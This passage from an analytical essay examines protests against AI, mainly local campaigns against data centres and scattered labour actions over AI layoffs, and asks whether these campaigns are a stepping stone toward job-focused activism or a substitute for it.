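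Activists seem to have learned that campaigns against data centres attract more support than campaigns against AI. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would make it easier to build power lines, pipelines, public transport and much else. Within hours of its release, opponents were planning to link it to data centres, according to Heatmap. The research group AI Now Institute called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry and objected that it would override local authorities' powers. A photograph published with Mills Rodrigo's article shows protesters on 30 November at the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the House of Representatives. The dispute has been more about electricity and local control than about jobs lost to AI.

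Outside the United States, too, workers have seldom protested over AI layoffs. The strike at Hyundai in South Korea is the clearest case of mass action over automation, but it involved a single company and a strong union that also wanted better pay. In India, IT workers' unions demonstrated in August 2025 after Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT company, announced about 12,000 job cuts. The company's chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI had made the workers unnecessary, which left the unions arguing about the cause as well as the cuts. In London, Google DeepMind staff voted to unionise, becoming the first at a leading AI laboratory to seek union recognition, but Britain's union federation, the TUC, reports that their complaint was about military and authoritarian uses of their work.

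### What counting protests can miss

News reports and election results show what people did, but they give much less evidence about why they did it or who stayed away. For example, someone holding a sign about water may also fear for their job.

They also favour events planned for an audience. A reporter can attend a rally outside OpenAI but will rarely hear about translators who agree among themselves to refuse a lower rate for correcting machine output. Some workers hide their discontent. Two of the electricians who spoke to Labor Notes used false names because their union's officers didn't want members to criticise data centres in public. As in the Swing riots, successes may also leave nothing to count, for example when a company drops an AI system after staff complain or a developer withdraws before a hearing.

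The evidence can also overstate opposition. Most towns that voted on data centres were ones where opponents were organised enough to get a measure on the ballot, so winning nearly all of those votes doesn't mean that opponents would win everywhere. Organisers also tend to announce how many cities took part in a protest, which sounds more impressive than how many people did. A protest in 50 cities could involve a thousand people or a hundred thousand.

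Even with these gaps, unreported protests are unlikely to explain much of the difference between how many people worry and how many act, because a strike large enough to stop a bank or a software company would be hard to miss.

### A first stage or a substitute

Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes scattered local objections growing into a national movement that crosses party lines. Lerner also sees a broad movement against the technology industry. On this view, it hardly matters that people started with their electricity bills, because they have learned how to run a campaign, met allies from the other party and seen politicians change their minds, and their networks will already exist when layoffs come. Irreplaceable is trying to connect the two issues now by putting jobs and bills in the same appeal.

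Others treat data centres as what Brookings, a think tank, calls "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future", including those over inequality and the power of technology companies. Campaigning against a proxy can use up people's anger without doing much about its cause. Companies can also deal with many local objections while cutting as many jobs as before. One developer in Maryland offered $110 million for schools and amenities, but local politicians still shelved the plan. If other developers offer cheaper electricity or build in deserts, much of the coalition may stop protesting.

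In *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, doubts that a wider movement will form unless jobs disappear quickly. He argues that sudden, deep job losses could bring longer protests than concerns about privacy or misinformation have. But if AI spreads slowly from one industry to the next, the strikes may be too far apart to join up. He notes that even climate marches of 250,000 to 400,000 people in New York were one-day events that did not lead to sustained protest. His argument fits Granovetter's model, because strikes that are years apart do little to bring in other workers.

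So far, the campaigns look more like a substitute for action on job loss than a step towards it. Hundreds of local governments have restricted data centres, while the marches that mention jobs have drawn small crowds and the only union among the October walkout's listed partners represents nurses. But most of the campaigns are less than two years old, and their organisers have had little reason to turn to layoffs while there were still data centres to stop. Ohio will be a good place to look for a change, because Conserve Ohio's volunteers have won in ten towns and now know thousands of sympathetic voters. If a large local employer replaced its office staff with AI, it would soon be clear whether those volunteers would also campaign to protect jobs.
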